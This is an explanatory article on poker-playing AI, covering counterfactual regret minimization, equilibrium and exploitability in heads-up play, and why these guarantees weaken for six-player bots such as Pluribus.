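# Superhuman multiplayer poker bots built from two-player methods, and how exploitable their strategies are

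## Background: poker as a game of hidden information, and how two-player bots learn it

Artificial intelligence researchers have used poker as a test problem for decades because players hold private cards, so no one at the table knows the full state of the game. Most of the theory concerns heads-up (two-player) poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus combines self-play (learning a strategy by playing against copies of itself, without human data) with search during the hand. The guarantees behind these methods hold only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A six-player bot can therefore beat its human opponents even though no one has shown that its strategy is close to an equilibrium or safe against opponents chosen to exploit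 it.

### The game and the unit of measurement

In the version that Brown and Sandholm used, each of the six players starts every hand with $10,000. Before the deal, one player puts in a small blind of $50 and the next a big blind of $100, so the starting stack is 100 big blinds. These forced bets give the players a pot to compete for. Each player then receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three community cards go face up on the table before the second round, a fourth before the third and a fifth before the last. Players call these four rounds the preflop, flop, turn and river.

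On each turn, a player can fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the hand and any chips the player has already put in the pot. Calling matches the largest contribution so far, and is known as checking when there is nothing to match. Raising puts in more than anyone else has. A raise must be at least $100 and at least as large as the previous raise in that round. In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet all their remaining chips, while in limit hold'em the rules fix the bet sizes. If only one player remains, that player takes the pot. Otherwise, the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand made from their own two cards and the five on the table. The seats then rotate and the stacks reset to $10,000, so that each hand counts as a separate sample of the same game.

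Researchers measure win rates in mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. At these stakes, 50 mbb/game is $5 a hand. Poker players more often use big blinds per hundred hands, and one big blind per hundred hands equals 10 mbb/game. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that, in heads-up play, professionals regard 50 mbb/game as a sizable margin and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game. At a six-player table, where each player pays the blinds only twice in six hands, a player who folds every hand loses 250 mbb/game.

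Luck outweighs margins of this size over short matches. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard deviation of a single hand of heads-up limit hold'em as about five big blinds, or 5,000 mbb. Over 10,000 hands, the standard error of the average is 50 mbb/game, as large as a good professional's edge. No-limit pots can grow much bigger.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

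Game theorists model hidden cards with information sets, which are groups of game states that the player to act cannot tell apart. A heads-up player who has just looked at two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands, and all 1,225 states belong to one information set. A strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions at each of a player's information sets. The probabilities must be the same for every state in a set because the player cannot tell those states apart. A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each player.

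Randomizing matters because a player's actions reveal information about their cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else will fold. The right play with strong cards thus depends on how the same player would have acted with weak ones, because opponents consider both when they interpret a bet. The value of a poker position therefore depends on the strategies that led to it, whereas a chess program can evaluate a position without knowing how the players reached it.

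A best response is the strategy that earns most against given, fixed strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, write σ for a profile, σᵢ for player i's part of it, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's part, and uᵢ for player i's expected winnings. Then σ is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

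uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

If the inequality never fails by more than a small amount ε, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one exact equilibrium, though finding one may be very hard.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate equilibrium with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each action at random with equal probability. Any reply has an equal chance of winning, losing or tying, so its average score is exactly 0, even if the opponent knows the strategy.

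The same protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game, that is, every game in which one player wins what the other loses. Suppose player 1 earns v in some equilibrium. If player 2 had another strategy that pushed player 1 below v, it would by the same stroke raise player 2's own winnings. Player 2 would want to switch, and the profile would not be an equilibrium after all. Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v against everything. (With a third player at the table the step fails, since the chips that player 1 loses may go to someone other than the player who switched.)

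The value of the game is v, which is zero in a fair game. A single hand of heads-up poker is not fair, because one player acts with more information. For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues proved that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. The players swap seats after each hand, so the advantage cancels, and an equilibrium player cannot lose on average over a pair of hands.

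A strategy that doesn't lose on average may still win less than it could. Against someone who always plays Rock, the equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors averages 0, while always playing Paper would average 1. In poker, the equilibrium strategy can still profit from an opponent's mistakes, because many of them lose money even against a player who doesn't try to exploit them. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an expected-value mistake, a player takes an action that loses chips against a perfect opponent. In a frequency mistake, a player takes an action that belongs in the equilibrium, but takes it too often or too rarely. All mistakes in rock-paper-scissors are frequency mistakes. Only expected-value mistakes lose chips against a fixed equilibrium strategy, because an opponent has to notice a frequency mistake and adapt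 to it to gain from it.

Exploitability measures the damage from both kinds of mistake at once. In a two-player zero-sum game it is the gap between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against its worst-case opponent:

exploitability of σ₁ = v − (the minimum of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) over all σ₂).

Suppose a player picks Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play Paper, which wins 1/2 of the rounds and loses 1/4, so the player's exploitability is 1/4. Against the equilibrium strategy, the same player breaks even on average, so even a long match between the two would not reveal the weakness. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, and a player close to equilibrium can lose only a little on average to any opponent.

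### Regret matching and counterfactual regret minimization

Nearly every strong heads-up bot of the past two decades has come from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a self-play algorithm that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. At each decision, the program tracks the regret for every action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy actually used, summed over past rounds. It then uses a rule called regret matching, setting negative totals to zero and playing each action with probability proportional to what remains. If no total is positive, it chooses uniformly at random.

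An invented decision between folding, calling and raising illustrates the arithmetic. Action values are in big blinds, counted from the moment of decision, so folding is always worth 0.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First pass: value of the action | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| First pass: regret | −4/3 | −1/3 | 5/3 |
| Second pass: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
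| Second pass: value of the action | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Second pass: regret | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total regret after two passes | −1/3 | 8/3 | 5/3 |
| Third pass: probability | 0 | 8/13 | 5/13 |

On the first pass the bot has no information, so it chooses each action with equal probability. Folding is worth 0, calling 1 and raising 3, so its average result is (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 4/3. Subtracting that average from each action's value gives the regrets. Only raising has a positive total, so the bot always raises on the second pass. The opponent's strategy has changed too. Perhaps the opponent folded too much when playing at random and now calls raises with good hands. Raising is now worth −1, which is also the bot's result for the pass. Folding would have been better by 1 and calling by 3. Adding these regrets to the old ones gives totals of −1/3 for folding, 8/3 for calling and 5/3 for raising. The positive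 totals sum to 13/3, so the bot next calls 8/13 of the time and raises 5/13. Folding did better than raising on the second pass, but the bot still doesn't fold because folding's total is negative.

Regret matching handles one decision, but a poker game has an enormous number of them. Treating each complete plan for the game as a single action is impractical because there are too many plans. Bowling and colleagues point out that Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10⁸⁶ complete plans, or deterministic strategies. CFR instead runs a separate regret matcher at each information set, so the memory it needs grows with the number of information sets rather than the number of plans.

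1. Set all regret totals to zero, so that both players begin by acting uniformly at random.
2. Go through the game tree using the current strategies. At each information set, compute what each action would earn if play continued with those strategies, and what the current mixture earns.
3. Add the differences to the regret totals. Weight each by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices would bring play to that information set if the player to act had tried to reach it.
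4. Add the strategies just used to a running average, in which each decision counts in proportion to how often the player's own choices led there.
5. Compute new strategies by regret matching and return to step 2.

The weighting in step 3 gives the method its name. "Counterfactual" refers to the assumption that the player steered toward the decision, whether or not the current strategy does so. Without it, a branch the bot has temporarily given up would receive no further updates, and the bot could never learn that the branch had become profitable. (The worked example took this weight to be 1 on both passes.)

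After many passes, the program outputs the running average from step 4 and discards the final strategy, which can be very different. In the example, if the bot's own play reached the decision equally often on both passes, the average after two passes is fold 1/6, call 1/6 and raise 2/3, quite unlike the third-pass mixture. The current strategies may keep cycling, as when two rock-paper-scissors players move from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock, while their averages settle.

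Zinkevich and colleagues proved that in a two-player zero-sum game the averages settle on an equilibrium. Their argument has three parts:

- A player's average regret for the game as a whole is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets.
- Under regret matching, the average regret over T passes is at most Δ·|I|·√|A|/√T, where Δ is the range of possible payoffs, |I| the player's number of information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them.
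- If both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

The last part has a short proof. Low regret means player 1's best fixed strategy against player 2's average strategy would have earned at most ε more than player 1 actually averaged. The same holds for player 2. Adding the two bounds cancels the players' actual average winnings, which sum to zero in a zero-sum game. The best responses to the two average strategies therefore earn at most 2ε together, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating. The bound shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many passes. This is a worst case, and practical versions of CFR often converge much faster.

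In the first large test, Zinkevich and colleagues could not fit heads-up limit hold'em into memory, so they merged similar hands to make a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, and solved that. The abstraction had 1.65 × 10¹² game states, compared with 9.17 × 10¹⁷ in the full game. Two billion passes took less than 14 days on four processors and brought exploitability down to 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. That figure applies only inside the abstraction. An opponent in the real game can use distinctions between hands that the bot treats as the same, and the theorem does not limit how much that opponent can win.

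### The heads-up record

Eight years later, in January 2015, a University of Alberta group from the same research tradition announced Cepheus, a strategy for the whole of heads-up limit hold'em, computed without abstraction. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+, a variant of CFR that resets negative regrets to zero after each pass, so that an action returns to use as soon as it starts to do well. The run took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines and reached an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game. They call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a perfect adversary who played 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of ending behind any strategy whose exploitability is 1 mbb/game or less. An equilibrium strategy can also win comfortably against people without adapting to them. Among visitors to its website who played at least 500 hands,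 Cepheus won 87 mbb/game from the strongest fifth.

The Alberta group could test its older bots against Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, and could also compute the exact exploitability of most of those bots. The bots' results against Cepheus diverged from their exploitability.

| Bot | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/game) | Exploitability (mbb/game) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 ± 2.6 | 441 |
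| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 ± 2.4 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 37 |

Polaris narrowly beat professionals in 2008, but a worst-case opponent could have won 235 mbb/game from it, more than ten times what it lost to Cepheus. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. Like the player who favours Rock, both bots have weaknesses that a fixed equilibrium opponent mostly does not exploit.

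No-limit hold'em is far larger, with more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points even for two players. In 2015 a team of professionals still beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb/game. Two programs later beat professionals within about a month of each other. Moravčík and colleagues tested DeepStack in November and December 2016 against 33 professionals, who played 44,852 hands. DeepStack computes a new strategy at each decision and uses a neural network to estimate what lies further ahead. It won 492 mbb/game, or 486 after a correction for luck. Only 11 of the professionals completed the requested 3,000 hands. These 11 lost 394 mbb/game on average, and DeepStack's lead of 70 mbb/game over the best of them was not statistically significant.

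In January 2017, Libratus faced stronger opponents, four leading heads-up specialists. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it beat them by 147 mbb/game over 120,000 hands. Libratus combined a blueprint strategy (a coarse strategy for the whole game, computed before play begins) with finer calculations during each hand. A third component, which Brown and Sandholm describe as self-improving in *Libratus*, added detail to the blueprint over time.

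Nobody can compute exact exploitability in a game of this size. Moravčík and colleagues instead used a local best response, an opponent that knows the bot's action probabilities and picks the best immediate action, assuming no more betting will follow. Its winnings are a lower bound on the bot's exploitability. It won 4,020 mbb/game from the 2016 version of Slumbot, a strong bot that relied on abstraction. That is more than five times what a player loses by folding every hand. It won nothing from DeepStack. This is good evidence that DeepStack is much harder to exploit than Slumbot, but a lower bound of zero doesn't rule out weaknesses that an opponent looking further ahead would find.

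As of 2026, the standard benchmark opponent for heads-up no-limit play is GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning and computes its strategy during the hand. According to Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, it beat the 2018 version of Slumbot in 2022 by 194 ± 41 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. General-purpose language models still lose to it, but by smaller margins than before. The best one Provost and colleagues tested, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/game, compared with 1,362 for GPT-4. Two months later, in *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) measured a loss of 132 ± 25 mbb/game for GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt, and 57 ± 21 when they gave it rules written by experienced players and selected to fit each situation.

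By that measure, the prompted model is stronger than Slumbot, which was built with heavy CFR computation. But the measure has the limitation already seen in the Cepheus matches. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so Provost and colleagues note that their benchmark measures only mistakes in expected value. They suspect that the language models are highly exploitable, because the models mix their actions too little and their bets reveal too much about their cards. They claim that their own program's exploitability is close to zero, but they report no measurement of it.

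## Choosing what a bot should aim for when there are more than two players

The heads-up bots computed a strategy close to an equilibrium and played it against every opponent. This works because an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game. With more players, equilibria are harder to compute or even approximate. If each player chooses a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Even when everyone starts from the same equilibrium, a player who sticks to it can lose when the others change their strategies.

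### Computing an equilibrium is hard

Algorithms can solve two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the game, but nobody has found such an algorithm for games in general. Complexity theorists study the problem through PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but may have no fast method for finding it. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium with four or more players is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and that two groups independently extended the result to three players. The result now also covers two-player games that need not be zero-sum.

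Zero-sum payoffs no longer make a game easier to solve once there is a third player. Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) point out in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player who makes no decisions and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. An algorithm that solves all three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve the hard two-player games.

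With more than two players, polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only a loose approximation to an equilibrium. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) reviews these guarantees for games with payoffs from 0 to 1. For three players, the best guarantee is that nobody can gain more than about 0.5 by switching strategy. A standard construction extends this one player at a time. It fixes an action for the new player, finds an approximate equilibrium among the rest, and then has the new player mix the fixed action with a best response. This turns a guarantee of α into one of 1/(2 − α), so 0.5 becomes 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 4/5 for six. In the six-player hold'em that Pluribus played, a player can lose 100 big blinds in a hand or win 500, so a guarantee of 4/5 would still allow a player to gain up to 480 big blinds a hand by switching. A good professional's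 edge is about 0.05. Tang and colleagues improve on the construction, but only when the number of players is sufficiently large.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that no fixed error smaller than the full payoff range is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players. Their proof assumes PPAD-ETH, a conjecture that the central problem of PPAD takes nearly exponential time. (Deng and colleagues cite recent preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude that report refutations of the related exponential time hypothesis, but note that these do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, which already allows for savings of the size reported.)

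These theorems concern worst-case games, and six-player hold'em may not be one of them. Self-play might still come close to an equilibrium there, but no general method offers a useful guarantee in advance. According to Brown and Sandholm, the algorithms that are certain to find an equilibrium can handle only a few strategies per player. A strategy profile can also count as close because each player would gain almost nothing by switching strategies, even if the profile is far from every exact equilibrium. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes three-player games in which such a profile is almost as far away as possible.

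### Parts of different equilibria need not fit together

If the players of a two-player zero-sum game each compute an equilibrium independently, their strategies form an equilibrium even if they found different ones. The Lemonade Stand Game shows how this fails with three players. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a version in which three players each choose one of twelve spots around an island, laid out like the hours on a clock. A player alone at a spot earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise. If two players choose the same spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three choose the same spot, they earn 8 each. The payoffs always add up to 24, so a player can earn more only if at least one other player earns less.

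Every evenly spaced layout, such as 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, is an equilibrium in which each player earns 8. Suppose Alice computes that layout and goes to 12 o'clock, Bob computes 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 1 o'clock, and Candy computes 2, 6 and 10 and goes to 2 o'clock. Alice and Candy earn 11 each, but Bob, who is between them, earns 2, the lowest possible payoff, even though all three followed an equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm use a version in which players can stand anywhere on a ring. It has infinitely many equilibria, so players who choose separately are unlikely to choose the same one.

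When two players in the game stand opposite each other, they share 18 and the third gets 6 wherever it stands. Zinkevich and colleagues ran tournaments of the game in 2009 and 2010, with nine teams and 100 rounds per match. Some pair stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first tournament and 96.7% in the second, compared with about 22.9% under random play. Success depended on finding a partner and getting it to settle on a layout. In a preliminary experiment, a program that never moved beat a variety of sophisticated ones.

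Poker offers fewer chances to coordinate like this, but it also has multiple equilibria. Even three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with four cards and a single round of betting, has infinitely many.

### An equilibrium strategy can lose when the others change

In the Lemonade example, the players never reached an equilibrium together. A game called Offense-Defense, from MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, shows that starting in one isn't enough either. Player 0 can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack the other. With a stake of 1, player 0 pays 1 to each attacker when relaxing and nothing when defending. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is attacking player 0, player 2 pays 1 to player 1, and the reverse holds too. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel. While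 player 0 relaxes, the payoffs are:

| Player 1 attacks | Player 2 attacks | Player 0 earns | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | Player 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 0 | Player 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | Player 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 0 | Player 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium because no player can gain by switching alone. Player 0 would still earn 0 by defending. If player 1 alone turns on player 0, player 1 wins 1 from player 0 but loses 1 to player 2. The same is true for player 2, with the roles reversed. Either switch makes player 0 lose 1, and if both players switch, each of them earns 1 and player 0 loses 2. The equilibrium condition doesn't limit these losses, because it considers only whether a player gains by switching alone.

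It is also an equilibrium for player 0 to defend while the other two attack each other. Everyone's payoff is again 0, but in this equilibrium player 0 cannot lose. Since both profiles are Nash equilibria, player 0 cannot use the equilibrium test to determine which strategy is safer.

### Three meanings of "exploitable"

Researchers traditionally define exploitability only for two-player zero-sum games, where it measures how far a strategy falls short of the value of the game. Games with more players need not have a single value, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) extends the term to whole strategy profiles, with zero again meaning a Nash equilibrium. This kind of measure describes incentives to switch strategies, and in Offense-Defense it can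 be zero for a player who stands to lose 2. It is therefore clearer to use separate names for three quantities.

The *deviation gain* of a profile σ is the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone:

deviation gain of σ = the maximum over players i and strategies σᵢ′ of [uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)].

If a bot's profile has a small deviation gain, a newcomer playing against five copies of the bot cannot win much, however well they play.

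*Vulnerability* concerns the reverse situation, in which one copy of the bot sits down with five strangers. MacQueen and Wright define it as the difference between what a strategy earns in its own profile and what it earns when the other players independently choose the strategies worst for it:

vulnerability of player i in σ = uᵢ(σ) − (the minimum of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ′) over all independent strategies σ₋ᵢ′ of the others).

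The definition applies whether or not the others have any reason to play this way. MacQueen and Wright also allow opponents to be limited to a narrower set of strategies, such as those that other self-play programs might learn, which gives a less pessimistic figure.

*Coalition loss* allows the other players to work as a team:

coalition loss of player i in σ = uᵢ(σ) − (the minimum of uᵢ(σᵢ, τ) over all joint strategies τ available to the team).

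The joint strategies available to a team depend on how its members can communicate. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes teams that cannot coordinate, teams that can agree on a plan before play, and teams that can also communicate during play. If the bot's strategy is fixed and the opponents know it, agreeing on a plan beforehand does not increase the most they can make the bot lose. A random mixture of plans cannot hurt the bot more than the worst plan in the mixture, and each opponent could play their part of that plan without an agreement. An agreement still makes it easier for opponents to settle on the same plan and to repay a member who gives up chips for it. Communication during the hand can increase the maximum loss, because opponents who share their cards can base decisions on combinations that none of them could see alone.

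In the relaxed equilibrium of Offense-Defense, the deviation gain is 0, while player 0's vulnerability and coalition loss are both 2. If player 0 defends instead, all three values are 0 for player 0.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a small deviation gain keeps the other two quantities small as well. Whatever player 1 loses when player 2 changes strategy, player 2 gains, so

u₁(σ) − min u₁(σ₁, σ₂′) = max u₂(σ₁, σ₂′) − u₂(σ).

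The left side is player 1's vulnerability, and the right side is the most player 2 could gain by switching, which cannot exceed the deviation gain. Because there is only one opponent, coalition loss equals vulnerability. The equality fails with a third player, who may collect some of player 1's losses or change strategy at the same time as player 2. MacQueen and Wright still prove bounds on vulnerability for some special classes of multiplayer game.

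### What a bot could aim for

A small change to Offense-Defense makes the possible objectives conflict. Suppose player 0 must pay a fee of 0.1 to defend, which the other two players split. It is still an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other, and in that equilibrium player 0 now strictly prefers relaxing to defending. If player 0 wants to minimize its worst possible loss, it defends, which limits the loss to 0.1. To maximize profit against the opponents it expects to face, it has to estimate how they behave. If each of them attacks player 0 with probability p, relaxing loses 2p on average, so it is better than defending only when p is below 0.05.

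Computing an approximate equilibrium requires no data about opponents, and no player can gain much by switching strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy can also work well in practice, but it comes with no guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues played an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker against ten programs from a class project, which used methods ranging from fixed rules to neural networks and opponent modelling. They chose a strategy from an infinite family of equilibria that had the best worst-case payoff against other members of the family. It finished first, with a total score of 2.81 against 2.54 for the runner-up. Student programs in a toy game are weak opposition, though, and the score depends partly on how much the worst entrants lost to everyone.

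A bot could aim for the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff, which holds whatever its opponents do. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) observes that opponents who can share all their information act as a single player, which makes the problem a two-player zero-sum game again. But the guarantee may be low. In the Lemonade Stand Game, a player who chooses a spot uniformly at random averages at least 6, compared with an equal share of 8. No strategy can guarantee more than 6, because two opponents can always stand opposite each other. In six-player hold'em, a player can already guarantee losing no more than 250 mbb/game by folding every hand. A better guarantee may exist, but a strategy designed against five colluding opponents may win little from ordinary ones.

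*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the guarantee can fall short of an equal share, even in a very simple symmetric game. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If they all agree, nobody gains or loses; otherwise the two in the majority earn 1/2 each and the odd one out loses 1. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability gives the best guarantee. If both opponents always choose 1, that strategy loses 1/2 on average, while a player who knew the opponents' strategy could also choose 1 and break even. Ge and colleagues conclude that a program must model its opponents to be sure of an equal share, and that even modeling them works only if they all use the same strategy and don't adapt too fast.

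That is an argument for aiming at profit against expected opponents. To test it, Ge and colleagues fixed the two opponents' strategy in the voting game so that they chose 1 with probability 0.51. Always choosing 1 then wins about 0.01 a round, and always choosing 0 loses about as much. Self-play from scratch, which learns nothing about the opponents, settled on the losing choice in 52% of runs. A learner trained against the opponents' strategy always found the winning choice. In a second game, with 30 players, self-play always reached an equilibrium strategy that lost 12.67 a game to the fixed opponents, while the learner won 1 a game. Ge and colleagues built these games to expose the weakness of self-play, and they gave the learner direct access to the opponents' strategy, which a poker bot would have to estimate. Adversarial opponents could also easily exploit the learner's strategies.

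Ge and colleagues argue that the assumption of identical opponents is reasonable where players join tables at random from a large pool. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the average result against n − 1 random members of a pool of N players differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from the result against n − 1 copies of the pool's average strategy. For six players, the bound is 32/N. Scaled to the range of payoffs in Pluribus's game, this bound falls below 50 mbb/game only when the pool has almost 200,000 players or more, though the actual difference could be much smaller.

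Recent poker research has also pursued profit directly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) measures how much a strategy wins from each opponent as a share of what a best response would win. But a program that adapts to its opponents can become exploitable itself, and Brown and Sandholm judged that existing methods needed too many hands to match human ability outside small games. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) proposes a compromise for two-player games, in which the program exploits an opponent only as far as it can without making its worst-case result lower than that of its starting strategy. The paper suggests that similar methods could work with more players, but notes that what counts as optimal is still an open question even in very small multiplayer games.

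### The objective chosen for Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm aimed for a program that "empirically consistently defeats human opponents, including elite human professionals", rather than for any of these solution concepts. In its announcement of Pluribus, Facebook AI (2019) adds that the program should win in the long run, and equates this with the usual meaning of "superhuman". Researchers can test whether a program meets this goal by playing matches, but nobody can compute its vulnerability exactly in a game of this size.

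The goal resembles profit against expected opponents, but Brown and Sandholm gave Pluribus no model of those opponents, and its strategy stays fixed whatever they do. The goal is therefore a standard for judging the finished bot, while the algorithm still minimizes regret, as in the heads-up bots.

The main objection is that a winning record shows only that a bot beat the opponents it faced. Facebook AI acknowledges that in other games machines sometimes did well at first, then lost once people discovered their weaknesses. It therefore requires a bot to keep winning after its opponents have had time to adapt, and considers thousands of hands over several days ample time. Brown and Sandholm mention that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players, who learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest this may have happened because the training methods were not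 guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, which would have made the programs unbeatable in those two-sided games.

With six players, Pluribus could be beaten even if it played an exact equilibrium. Because its strategy is fixed, an opponent who finds a profitable weakness can keep exploiting it. Players who study the bot for months, or use software to search for a best response, could do much better than the professionals did in the original matches, and this would not contradict the results of those matches.

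## Running counterfactual regret minimization with three or more players

Counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play algorithm behind the heads-up bots, needs almost no change with three or more players. The only difference is that the weight on each update includes the choices of all the other players instead of one opponent's. Each player's average regret still shrinks to zero, but the averaged strategies the program outputs may not be close to an equilibrium.

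### Where the two-player proof breaks down

The bound on average regret concerns one player at a time and holds whatever the others do, so extra players leave it intact. The trouble comes in getting from low regret to an equilibrium. Write σᵢᵗ for player i's strategy on pass t and σ̄ᵢ for its average over all T passes. With a single opponent, a fixed strategy earns the same on average over the passes as it would against the opponent's average strategy. With two opponents, the corresponding equation

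(1/T) Σₜ u₁(σ₁′, σ₂ᵗ, σ₃ᵗ) = u₁(σ₁′, σ̄₂, σ̄₃)

can be false, because player 1's winnings depend on what the opponents do in combination. Suppose players 2 and 3 both bluff on odd passes and never on even ones. On average each bluffs half the time, and they always bluff together. Two players who independently bluff half the time would both bluff only a quarter of the time.

If the equation always held, the rest of the proof would work for three players, because their winnings sum to zero and would cancel as before. Average regrets below ε would then give a 3ε-Nash equilibrium. MacQueen and Wright prove such a result for games made up of separate constant-sum contests between pairs of players. Giving up zero-sum payoffs weakens the guarantee less than adding a player does. In *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Gibson (2013) shows that if two players' winnings always sum to between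 −δ and δ and both average regrets are at most ε, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium.

For any number of players, low regret does imply that joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a moderator who picks one of the T passes at random and has everyone play their strategies from that pass. Low regret means that no player could gain much by ignoring the moderator and committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Formally, a distribution μ over strategy profiles is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed strategy σᵢ′,

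E[uᵢ(σ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ)],

where E is the average over profiles σ chosen according to μ. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

The condition is weak enough to allow plainly bad play. In an example from Gibson's paper, the row player has these payoffs and the column player always earns 0:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 1 |

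Suppose the moderator picks A and a half the time, B and b a quarter of the time, and C and b a quarter of the time. The row player earns 1.25 on average by following the moderator. Committing to A would earn 0.5, committing to B would earn 1, and committing to C would earn 0, so the row player has no reason to refuse the moderator's picks. Yet the row player plays C a quarter of the time, even though C earns 1 less than B in both columns.

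Self-play may also fail to converge. In a 1964 example by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns a point if the numbers match, and the second earns a point by choosing the next number up from the first player's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise, neither earns anything. Both players use fictitious play, an older self-play method in which each player best-responds to the opponent's average past choices. They cycle through the three numbers, staying on each for longer than the last, so even their averages keep swinging and never approach the equilibrium, in which both choose at random.

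### Playing one part alone

In self-play, the players learn from the same history, so their strategies can become correlated even without a moderator. A bot that plays new opponents uses only its own part of that joint strategy, called its marginal strategy. CFR already outputs marginal strategies, because it averages each player's strategies separately and doesn't record which ones occurred together.

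A coordination game used by MacQueen and Wright shows how players can lose the benefit of coordination when they play their marginal strategies independently. Two players each choose a or b, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose that in self-play they both choose a on half of the passes and both choose b on the other half, so they always match and earn 1. Each player's marginal strategy is to choose a or b with equal probability. If they now use these strategies independently, they match only half the time, and each averages 0.5.

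The separated strategies in that game still form an equilibrium, since neither choice does better against a random partner. With other payoffs, separated strategies may not form an equilibrium. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0 if both choose a, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 if both choose b, and each loses 1 if their choices differ. Splitting joint play evenly between the two matches gives each player an average of 0.5. After separation, each averages −0.25, and the first player could raise that to 0 by always choosing a.

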